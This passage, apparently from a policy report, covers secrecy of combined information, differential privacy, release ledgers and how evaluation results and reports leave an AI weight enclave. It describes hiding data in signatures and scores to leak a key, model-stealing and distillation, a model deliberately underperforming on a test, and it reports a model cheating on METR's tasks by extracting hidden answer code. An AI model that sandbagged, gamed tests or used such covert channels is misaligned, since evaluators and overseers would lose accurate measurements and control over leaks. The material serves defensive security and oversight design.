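Protecting a secret that harmless records reveal together can require classifying most of them. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission considered shipping records that each showed a minor quantity of material but together revealed a significant total. It concluded that enough of the records had to be classified that the rest would not reveal the total. If any 20 of 100 records would reveal it, at most 19 can be unclassified and the other 81 must be classified, even though each is harmless by itself.

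The alternative requires a threshold that is hard to set. Quist cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody could say whether 23 locations were classified, or 499. Real guides for secret communications equipment classified any "substantially complete" list of the equipment at a site, and he asks whether that meant 75% of the items or 99%. Whoever picks the figure is deciding what is secret, which the staff who apply the guides have no authority to do. In 1956 a Pentagon committee of retired senior officers, chaired by a former assistant secretary, called classifying such collections an "attempt to do the impossible".

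With the split keys described earlier, either custodian's piece is harmless alone, but the two together reveal the whole key. Quist is therefore wrong to argue that releasing any number of unclassified items does no damage because each release does none and a sum of zeros is zero. His practical advice still works, because keeping either piece secret protects the key.

The harder problem is foreseeing what a reader could infer by combining a release with earlier ones. Quist says a classifier must assume that the reader is an expert who knows all the related information already released as unclassified. No reviewer can remember all of that, so she needs a record of past releases to follow this rule properly, and both remedies depend on that record.

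Quist also considered whether many Confidential items could add up to a Secret collection. On his illustrative scale, one Secret item does as much damage as 100 different Confidential ones. Someone cleared only for Confidential material could then read two reports, with 60 and 50 different items, and know more than their clearance allowed. Quist thought the idea sound in theory but perhaps unworkable. A guard would be even less able to apply it, because the reader combines the items after the transfers are over.

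### The mosaic argument in court

An adversary can infer a secret from many harmless pieces of information. This is the mosaic effect, which American courts call the mosaic theory, and the government has long used it to justify withholding the pieces.

In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld the CIA's right to review former officer Victor Marchetti's writing about the agency before publication and remove classified material. The judges reasoned that an item that looks trivial to an outsider "may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued, alleging that the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages. The court let the government refuse to confirm or deny this, comparing modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces.

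The Supreme Court considered the argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two requesters wanted to know who had carried out research for MKULTRA, a secret CIA programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court allowed the CIA to withhold the researchers' names. It also allowed the agency to withhold the names of institutions where they had worked, because an observer could use an institution's name to identify the researcher.

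A lower court suggested a less drastic remedy in 1978. The National Security Council had refused to release a list of its studies, including the unclassified titles, because the list would show foreign analysts what worried the president and when. The judge agreed, but he left the requester free to ask for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. Scrambling would remove the sequence, which posed most of the danger, without withholding the titles. The rule that gave the ship-position messages new serial numbers works the same way.

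David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, made the best-known criticism in 2005. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, he accepted that harmless information can become dangerous when combined, but said that the argument "could be extended to apply to pretty much anything". A requester can hardly rebut a claim that some unknown adversary might use a fact in some unknown way. Agencies may therefore use this argument when their other reasons for withholding information are weak.

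His worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*. After the September 2001 attacks, the government closed a class of deportation hearings to the press and public. It argued that terrorists could piece together details from the hearings, and the court accepted this for all of them without examining them individually. Pozen also pointed out that people always combine what they learn, so every dispute about secrecy involves a mosaic. He thought judges should ask for the same evidence whether or not the government uses the word "mosaic".

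He knew of only one Freedom of Information case that the government had lost after making the argument. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter wanted summary figures on how often the FBI used warrants that let it search a place without immediately telling the target. The government argued that criminals could use the figures to adapt. The court did its own analysis, found the threat unconvincing and ordered the release. The government's long run of victories is weaker evidence of abuse than it seems because, as Pozen acknowledged, the government wins most national security cases anyway.

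The government replies that its agencies know best which facts an adversary could combine, because they do this work themselves. Courts cannot easily check this claim without seeing the other information involved, which is secret. The FBI also tried to support the argument with a test involving seemingly innocuous information it had released under the Freedom of Information Act. Senior Judge Williams recounts in an appeals court opinion that FBI director William Webster described the test, which he called "Operation Mosaic", in a 1982 article.

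The government's own conduct supports the factual half of its case. In 2005 US intelligence agencies opened a centre to collect freely available information, down to slogans on T-shirts. Agencies that piece together such information have good reason to expect that their adversaries do too. Pallitto (2013), in *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation*, objects that officials use the theory both to restrict what the public can learn and to expand what the government may collect, and he wants courts to limit both uses.

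Jaffer (2010) observes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact but is usually used as an argument. The dispute is therefore about proof. Another expert can test a claim that names the secret, the items already released and the step that joins them, but not a claim that somebody might someday find a use for an item.

A release reviewer should have to meet the first standard. If she may stop a file because of an unspecified mosaic, she may stop any file, and nothing limits her false alarm rate. Writing down the inference lets a colleague check it and the owner add it to the classification guide. This standard will miss combinations that she only suspects. An owner who wants to catch those must accept many more blocked files, and should at least count them.

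### Where accumulation can be measured

*Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, founded an exact theory of how harmless statistics about groups of people add up to a secret.

They imagined a database with one secret bit, 0 or 1, for each of *n* people, recording, say, whether the person has a certain disease. An analyst may choose any group and ask how many of its members have a 1. To protect individuals, the database's owner gives only approximate answers, each wrong by at most *E*.

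Suppose the analyst has asked about every possible group. She then searches for any list of *n* bits that fits all the answers to within *E*, and one must exist because the true list fits. Let *S* be the group of people whom her list marks 1 although their true bit is 0. The true count for *S* is 0, and her list's count is the size of *S*. The owner's answer for *S* lies within *E* of both, so *S* has at most 2*E* members. By the same reasoning, she wrongly marks at most 2*E* people 0, so her list is wrong about at most 4*E* people in total. With 10,000 people and answers wrong by up to 100, she gets at least 96% of the secret bits right.

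Nobody could ask about every group of people in a database of 10,000, because there are 2^10,000 of them. Dinur and Nissim's more worrying result was that an analyst can recover nearly the whole database without asking about every group, if the errors are much smaller than the square root of *n*. She needs only ordinary computing power and a number of random questions not hugely larger than *n*. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so answers wrong by only a few people would be dangerous.

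The ship messages have a related weakness. Each position is rounded to a tenth of a degree, but a reader who fits a straight line through thirty messages from a ship on a steady course can place the ship much more precisely than any one message does. The reader can then better judge how precise the sensor is.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits the damage from a series of releases. The owner adds random noise to each answer. A method has privacy loss ε if, for any two databases that differ in one person's data and for any set of possible outputs *T*,

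Pr[output from the first is in *T*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from the second is in *T*].

When ε is small, the answer would have been almost as likely if that person's data had been different, so it reveals little about them. This guarantee holds whatever else the adversary knows, and a human reviewer can't promise that.

If each of *k* answers uses fresh noise and has loss ε, the total loss is at most *k* × ε. The probability of the whole series is a product of *k* probabilities, and each can change by at most a factor of e^ε, so the product can change by at most a factor of e^(*k*ε). Later theorems give a smaller limit for long series if the owner accepts a small chance of a larger loss.

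Suppose an agency with 3,000 employees wants to publish, every week, how many of them are abroad, without revealing whether any particular person is. It sets a total privacy budget of 1 and plans to publish for 20 weeks, so each figure can use ε = 0.05. Because one person changes each count by at most one, the usual method adds noise averaging 1/ε in size, which here is 20 people. If about 600 employees are abroad, the published figure will typically be wrong by about 3%.

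Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain employee is abroad throughout this period. The table shows the highest confidence the published figures could give him.

| Figures published at a loss of 0.05 each | Total loss | Adversary's highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 51% |
| 20 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.3% |

After 20 weeks the agency has used up its budget and must stop. Publishing for a year would have required noise averaging 52 people a week, an error of nearly 9%. With a budget, the owner must decide at the start how many releases to make and how accurate each must be. None of the review procedures described so far requires that decision.

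### Why prose has no budget

The method needs a database with a separate record for each person and a program that adds noise with known probabilities, and an engineer's report has neither. The vehicle's operating depth affects drawings, orders, test results and training notes, and no single record contains it. To calculate how much a sentence reveals about the depth, an owner would need to know how likely the engineer was to write that sentence for every possible depth. Nobody knows those probabilities, and adding random errors to the report would make it useless to the steel supplier.

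Differential privacy can also protect the wrong thing, because it hides individual records but allows accurate totals. In the Army case, the total was the secret, and the regulation had treated the individual ratings as harmless. A perfectly run privacy budget could have hidden any one unit's rating while still releasing a good estimate of the readiness of all 168.

The only comparable limit for prose is the egress cap. It applies however many releases there are, but as shown earlier, it is far too high to protect a secret as small as a depth.

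### Models that leak through their answers

A language model that answers customers resembles Dinur and Nissim's database because each answer depends on a large collection of secret numbers. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that ordinary responses could reveal some of those numbers.

At the time, some companies' interfaces returned numerical scores along with the generated text. The model's last layer produced every set of scores, so a large enough collection revealed facts about that layer that no single response contained. For less than $20, the researchers recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, apart from a mathematical ambiguity that does not affect how it works. They also found the internal width of a newer one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

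The layer is a small part of a model and useless without the rest, so the attack was far from a theft of the weights. The researchers told the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but the remedy is still instructive. The companies restricted what a response could contain rather than trying to detect suspicious responses, since each response was a normal reply to a permitted request.

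Restricting the format does not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another to copy its abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to US lawmakers that month. Both accusers have a commercial interest in such claims, and Anthropic's figures come from its own logs.

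If the figures are right, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, no more than a busy legitimate customer might make. A reviewer reading any single answer would have had no reason to stop it, because the company had meant to sell it. A label reading "model output, releasable to customers" would have been correct for all 16 million answers. As in the Army case, the answers were worth protecting only as a collection.

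Distillation does not copy the weights, and the copier still has to train his own model, so an owner may regard it as a lesser loss. But a cap chosen to protect the weights will not prevent distillation. At two kilobytes an answer, 16 million answers come to about 32 gigabytes, which could leave a research enclave in about 140 days under the cap of 228 megabytes a day worked out earlier.

Combining permitted operations inside the enclave's computers, mentioned earlier, is a related problem. *Security Architecture Overview*, a summary of the SL5 security design, describes two promising ways to prevent it. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the chip's built-in software verifies the sequence of tasks as well as each task. The other approach admits only fixed bundles of operations that someone has checked for leaks, singly and in combination. Both are feasible because a chip has a limited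 set of precisely defined operations, whereas nobody can list all the sentences an engineer might write.

### What a release ledger would record

The remaining option is to keep track of what has already left, as the Army claimed to do. A guard or reviewer would check a permanent record of past releases, or release ledger, before each new one. DCSA's transfer records already cover who sent which file, where and why. A ledger would also need an exact copy or a hash of what left, a list of everyone known to have received it, and the earlier releases on the same subject. Most importantly, it would need to state which protected facts each item bears on.

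The invented ledger below tracks what outsiders know about the underwater vehicle's operating depth. At first they know only that it is between 100 and 1,000 metres. A different reviewer handled each file.

| Release | Recipient | What a reader can infer | Depths still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order for windows rated to 800 metres | Glass maker | The vehicle goes no deeper than its windows allow | 100–800 metres |
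| Order for batteries that must work at 300 metres | Battery maker | The vehicle goes at least that deep | 300–800 metres |
| Certificate that hull plates held at 61 bar | Steel supplier | Yards test at 1.25 to 2 times the working pressure | 300–490 metres |
| Training note giving this yard's test factor as 1.5 | Technical college | 61 divided by 1.5 is about 41 bar | About 400 metres |

No single release gives the depth. The training note doesn't mention the vehicle, and a reviewer who saw only that file would be right to call it harmless. With the ledger, the owner could require that releases never let outsiders narrow the depth to a range under 300 metres. The guard would then stop the steel certificate, which would narrow the range to 190 metres. This is a crude privacy budget, based on a person's estimate instead of a theorem.

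The order of requests would affect what could be released. If the certificate had already left, the training note would have to stay inside, though it would have been harmless a month earlier. A trivial early release could use up the margin that an important later one needed, so somebody would have to set priorities.

A ledger works only for facts that its owner has listed. Nobody can search all the combinations, since 10,000 releases contain about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Reviewers would have to organise the entries by protected fact and fill in the third column of the table themselves. A language model could help by comparing a new file with past releases on the same subject, but the filter studies described earlier tested documents or sentences one at a time, so they don't measure how many combinations that reveal a protected fact it would miss.

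The ledger also would not contain what outsiders learn elsewhere. The battery maker might publish its own brochure, an ally might release a photograph, or a former employee might talk. Several recipients could pool what they received, and the ledger can allow for this only by treating them all as one reader. That assumption is safe but uses up the margin faster. The opposite problem arises when one reader poses as many, as Anthropic says its rivals did with 24,000 accounts. A ledger with a separate total for each account would have shown nothing unusual unless something else linked the accounts.

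Refusals can leak as well. If the steel supplier gets a pressure certificate for every vehicle except one, it learns that the missing figure would reveal something. Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim studied this problem for databases in 2005. They proposed basing each refusal only on the questions and answers the requester already has, not on the true answer to the new question. Under that rule, the shipyard would withhold pressure certificates for all its vehicles.

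The finished ledger would be a more valuable target than any file it describes, because it would list the protected facts, everything outsiders could use to infer them, and how close outsiders had come to doing so. Its owner would have to keep it on the high side at the highest classification level, where some of the reviewers who need it might not be cleared to read it.

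## Evaluation results leaving a weight enclave

An evaluation may produce thousands of pages of model answers, but its result can be a single number. Of all the enclave's outputs, scores are the most like the ship-position message, which suited machine rules well. Evaluators also write reports that include examples of what the model did, and these reports are much harder to check.

### A release record for one score

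Suppose a company tests an unreleased model on 400 chemistry questions and the model answers 248 correctly. A scoring program inside the enclave writes this invented record:

| Field | Value | What limits the sender's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | M-0417 | Must be on a list that staff wrote before the test |
| Test identifier | CHEM-12 | Must be on a list of approved tests |
| Sample count | 400 | Must match the number of questions listed for CHEM-12 |
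| Score | 0.62 | Two decimal places, from 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Error range | ±0.05 | The guard calculates it from the count and the score |
| Program signature | 64 bytes | The guard checks it, then removes it |

The error range allows for luck in the choice of questions. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here about 0.024, and the usual 95% range extends two standard errors either side of the score. Rounding moves the score by at most 0.005, about a tenth of that distance. It therefore removes the extra digits in which a dishonest sender could have hidden a message, while losing almost no information an honest reader could use.

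The format check leaves the score as the only field the sender can vary, so each record carries less than seven bits. The sender can still report a false score or use scores as a code, with 0.61 and 0.62 standing for different messages. The order and timing of the records could carry a little more information, but the company can prevent that by sending them in one sorted batch each night.

If the guard passed on the signature, that field could leak more than any other. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so one record has many valid signatures. A subverted scoring program could try random numbers, about a million on average, until the last 20 bits of the signature matched part of a secret. Thirteen records would carry a 256-bit key this way, compared with 39 if the program used the scores. The mathematician Gustavus Simmons described hidden channels of this kind in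 1983. The guard can close this one by replacing the program's signature with its own.

The label check uses that signature to confirm that the approved scoring program wrote the record, so an insider can no longer type in a score by hand. This makes a label attached when the record is created worth trusting. But the program could have tested the wrong model under the name M-0417, unless it also compares a hash of the weights it loaded with the listed hash. The label also doesn't show whether the model tried, since a model that recognised the test and deliberately did badly would still get a genuine signature on its low score.

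The two approvers add a check on the circumstances of the test and its release. One, from the evaluation team, confirms that the test ran as planned. The other, from security, confirms that the recipient may know the model exists, which can be more sensitive than the score. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. Protected information includes the model's capabilities, the timing of its evaluation and the name of its developer. Approvers will add little if they see fifty near-identical records a day, so they should approve each test and its recipients once, in advance. Either way, they cannot see a code hidden in the scores.

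The ledger catches releases that reveal more together than they do separately. If the company released the score on all 400 questions and then on 399 of them, to four decimal places, the second score would be 0.6190 if the model had answered the missing question correctly and 0.6216 if it had not. Rounding to two decimal places hides this difference, but someone who can request scores on many overlapping subsets may still be able to work out the answer, so the ledger should refuse a test that nearly repeats an earlier one. It can also show that thirty weekly scores would reveal how fast the model is improving. As with the Army's readiness ratings, a privacy budget would not hide that trend.

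All four checks can stop a record from leaving, but they can't prevent the company from withholding a score it dislikes. Medical researchers can be similarly tempted not to report failed drug trials, so many countries and journals require them to register a trial before it starts. An enclave's owner could likewise publish its list of planned tests and have the guard send "withheld" in place of any missing score. Outsiders could then count the missing scores, though they would also learn that a result existed, which is a small leak.

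### How research data centres check tables

Secure research data centres, which British researchers call trusted research environments, have a long record of releasing results from confidential data. A researcher analyses hospital or tax records on the centre's computers and cannot copy anything out. She submits her tables and charts to staff, who decide whether to release them. Two expert staff typically check each output, according to DARE UK's *SACRO*, a project page from a British programme that develops such centres.

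Suppose a table shows that 60, 45, 33 and 2 people in four towns have a rare disease, with a total of 140. One of the two patients in the last town could work out that the other is a particular neighbour. Centres therefore set a minimum cell count, often ten. The checker must blank the 2 and also either a second cell or the total, since otherwise anyone could recover the 2 by subtracting the other three figures from the total. Sums of money need a further rule, because if one of the ten firms in a cell has 95% of the turnover, the cell's total nearly reveals that firm's turnover.

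Centres differ in how strictly they apply these limits. Under rules-based checking, a cell below ten never leaves. This is quick and consistent, but it would block a table showing that a town has three hospitals, which anyone can count. It would also pass a table showing that all twelve men in one workshop tested positive for a drug, which reveals each man's result. Under judgement-based checking, usually called principles-based, ten is only a starting point. A checker may release the hospital table and stop the drug table if she can explain why. Checkers need better training for this, and two of them may reach different answers.

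SACRO, a project led by Jim Smith of the University of the West of England, uses software to check results against disclosure rules before staff decide whether to release them. According to slides from DARE UK (2024), the researcher works in ordinary statistical software (Stata, R or Python), and a program called ACRO assesses her results against the centre's "risk appetite", its stated tolerance for disclosure. Staff then receive her request with the results and the risk analysis. The project also published the *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023), a set of principles it drew up after consulting the public and others.

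The published arguments for SACRO are mainly about cost and delay. Smith, Albashir and colleagues call manual checking "a major bottleneck" in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, and DARE UK describes two-person checking as a significant expense. More recently, DARE UK has invited researchers to report their turnaround times in a survey, so good figures on delay may be scarce. Evidence on errors is indirect. DARE UK wants to reduce inconsistent behaviour between centres, and if two centres with the same tolerance for risk reach opposite decisions on the same table, one of them is wrong. Errors would be difficult to count directly because a missed disclosure usually leaves no trace.

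An enclave could copy most of this. If it produced fifty score tables a day and two people each spent ten minutes on every table, checking would take almost 17 hours of staff time. If software cleared the 45 that met every rule, checking the other five would take 100 minutes. The enclave could also apply the minimum count by leaving very small tests off the approved list, because a score on three questions nearly reveals which ones the model can answer.

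The centres also have to judge weights, because some researchers train AI models on patient records and want to take the models away. DARE UK's *Semi-automated Checking of Research Outputs and Support for AI (SACRO)* explains that SACRO now includes tools for assessing the risk that weights reveal information about patients. A centre can release the weights if they reveal little enough about any patient. In a weight enclave the weights are themselves the secret, so no such test could clear them.

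The precedent is weaker when it comes to reviewers' motives. A checker at a research data centre protects patients' privacy and has no stake in whether a drug worked, but an AI company's reviewer works for the organisation that the result may embarrass.

### Why a score needs an explanation

That conflict would be easier to contain if evaluators released only scores, but METR (2026) showed in June how little a score can mean by itself. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks to find its time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

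The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating. It was about 11.3 hours (95% range 5 to 40) if they counted as failures, 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

A release record with the first figure and its error range would pass every check described above and still mislead its reader, because the error range accounts for sampling error but not for the decision about cheating. The reader needs a free-text paragraph explaining that decision, and probably an example of the cheating. The example may contain the model's raw reasoning, which is the developer's secret, and can reveal a hidden test, which is the evaluator's.

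The evaluator's need for privacy often gets less attention than the developer's. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that each needs protection from the other, and explores cryptographic and hardware methods. These methods work well for scores. An evaluator could send encrypted questions to a secure chip that runs the test and releases only the result, so neither party sees the other's material. They help much less with a written report, because someone on the developer's side still wants to read it before it leaves.

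### What evaluators say about developers' review

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public post. METR said both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check the post for confidential information rather than approve its conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It also said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

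In an online comment, Lucas Sato of METR listed what an earlier review of this kind cut from METR's 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some context about an interim report, and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. However, extracts like these would let an outsider check whether METR had interpreted the model's behaviour correctly.

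Government evaluators can also depend on the developer to publish their findings. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said that it had worked with the UK and US government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It reported their findings in its system cards, the documents it publishes with a new model, "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides what is relevant. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also publishes some results itself.

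To let an outsider judge its redactions, Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, including five passages omitted from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the redactions by their scope, their stated reasons, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they were relevant to any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR agreed that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic's interests somewhat without telling the public much about the risk. But it thought that some of the information in one passage could safely have been published, and that the material in one passage redacted as "intellectual property" was only commercially sensitive.

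This is good evidence about five redactions, but the review did not cover every omission. Anthropic also told METR things in private that were not in the report, and METR did not judge whether each of them belonged there. METR made some of them public, including that a scan for harmful incentives had failed to run on 4% of the model's training environments. It also published several criticisms of Anthropic's reasoning.

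### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, developers promised to go further and let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators could then read the transcripts on the high side, so only their conclusions and a few examples would have to leave. Each released page would matter more, because readers outside the enclave could not check it against the underlying data.

Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Outsiders had usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But some of the worst risks may arise much earlier, while the company uses the model internally, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

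Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's published principles for assessors also asked for time to fix problems before publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control on 5 October and feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that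 it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators, the lowest of which needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, started in that tier.

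OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo announced its part in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, published its conditions in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The known terms vary a good deal:

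| Evaluator and company | What the company can hold back | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Narrowly defined redactions, with no veto over findings | It may dispute a redaction publicly without revealing the text |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The whole publication, which needs approval | Anthropic will consider wider rights after the first review |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | It may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
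| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | It may say whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Under an unusual rule in Apollo's terms, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in an interview only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a fair purpose, since an engineer may misremember. But when Apollo can't confirm a damaging remark independently, OpenAI decides whether it can be published. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse lightly.

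The restriction on what Transluce can report about internal-only models is more worrying. Applying it takes no judgement, like applying a format whitelist, and it blocks the findings that Apollo considers most urgent. Transluce will have access to at least one such model and can report on it only to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, and Transluce itself said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could approve members of the research teams and choose which staff they spoke to. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat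 Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it and the partners were credible.

### When the secrecy reviewer has something to lose

Companies have real secrets to protect, and Anthropic argues that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. But the same sentence can be both a trade secret and the main evidence of a risk. For example, METR's confidence in OpenAI's safety practices rested partly on OpenAI not training its models against their written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. If a company did train that way, a secrecy reviewer could in good faith remove that fact as a detail of the training method, even though it would be one of the most important facts in the report.

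An outsider cannot tell an honest redaction from a self-serving one, because the evidence is in the missing text. The reviewer may not know which kind she has made either. She will read a paragraph more carefully if it makes her employer look bad, so she is more likely to notice a secret in it.

Edits to wording are harder to detect than cuts. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, says OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and removed non-public data. The researchers said their main conclusions stood. Protecting a secret may require deleting a number, but it rarely requires changing the tone. More than 200 scientists and researchers have since signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews and for evaluators to be protected from retaliation.

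US intelligence agencies have worked with this conflict for half a century. Many of their employees must submit what they write about their work for review before publication, often for the rest of their lives. The *Marchetti* ruling of 1972, described earlier, also suggested that the CIA should respond to submissions within 30 days. CIA reviewers then demanded more than 300 cuts in Marchetti's book but reduced these to 168. The publisher left blanks for those cuts and printed the restored passages in bold, so readers could see what the agency had first wanted to hide.

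The courts have mostly sided with the agencies. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review, and in 1980 the Supreme Court made him give up his earnings even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Five former officials sued in 2019, complaining of vague standards, long waits and favourable treatment for some authors, and lost on appeal in 2021. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, who had both worked in government, wrote in 2015 that the review system was broken, criticising its breadth and delays.

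The review of John Bolton's memoir of his time as President Trump's national security adviser shows why motive is hard to prove. In 2020, after a review of several months, Ellen Knight, a career official, concluded that the edited manuscript contained no classified information. The White House then had a political appointee review it again, and he concluded that it still did. Knight later said, through her lawyer, that appointees had tried to misuse her review to block the book. But a federal judge who saw the disputed passages thought that Bolton had probably exposed classified information. Knight and the judge could both be right, because an official with a bad motive can still find real secrets.

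The executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI contains a similar promise. These rules are worth having, but they are easy to evade because a reviewer can nearly always name a legitimate reason to withhold something.

### Four remedies

The easiest remedy is to make reviewers give a written reason for each cut. The published report would show where the cut was, how long it was and which category of secret it protected. The company could also list those categories before the evaluation begins, as a classification guide does, and agree not to cut anything outside them. METR could catch the mislabelled redaction in Anthropic's report only because Anthropic had stated a reason. Written reasons do little when nobody outside the company can compare them with the text that was cut.

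Deadlines limit delay, which can suppress a finding as effectively as cutting it if the report arrives after the company has replaced the model. Some delay is reasonable, and software researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Automatic publication at the deadline would push the company to hurry, but it would break the rule that a guard should fail closed. A better default would be to send the report to an outside reviewer and let the evaluator announce that the deadline had passed.

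An appeal lets someone other than the person who made a redaction review it. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report. A manager who knows that directors will read the original has a reason to redact less, but the committee is still part of the organisation under review. People who ask the US government to release old classified records have a more independent route, an appeals panel drawn from several agencies. The panel has released at least part of most documents that reached it. People probably appeal the most doubtful refusals, so this does not mean that most refusals are wrong, but it suggests that an agency judging its own secrets tends to keep too many.

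The strongest remedy is a reviewer outside the developer who can read everything and overrule redactions. The evaluator should not fill that role, since it wants its report to appear intact. An evaluator may also have commercial ties to the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay it directly for its work. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs and equipment.

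Every outside reader also adds a way for information to leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believed that they had reached nothing sensitive. An outside reviewer should therefore read the full report on the company's premises and take away only her decision. None of the published agreements lets anyone outside the company overrule a redaction, although METR can say publicly that Anthropic has cut too much.

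## Logs, transcripts and generated text leaving a weight enclave

Evaluators may write a few dozen pages about a model, which is short enough for a company to debate each paragraph. The rest of the text an enclave produces is far too long for that. Servers write logs, which are running records of what each program did. AI agents leave transcripts of every instruction they received, file they read and step they took, and models produce answers and computer code. All of this text is free-form, and machines write it faster than people can read it.

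A gigabyte of English text is about 170 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 11,300 hours to read it, or more than five years of full-time work. The table applies that reading rate to four daily flows. The first is the cap calculated earlier for a research enclave. The second assumes that each agent writes 50 tokens a second day and night, at about four bytes a token. The third is the public service that was too large for the research enclave's cap. The fourth is the traffic in one of the examples in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

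| Daily flow | Volume | Reading time | Readers needed, at eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything a capped research enclave may send | 228 megabytes | 2,600 hours | 320 |
| Text written by 1,000 agents | 17 gigabytes | 196,000 hours | 24,500 |
| Ten million one-page answers | 20 gigabytes | 227,000 hours | 28,300 |
| Traffic in the example by Rinberg and colleagues | 1 terabyte | 11.3 million hours | 1.4 million |

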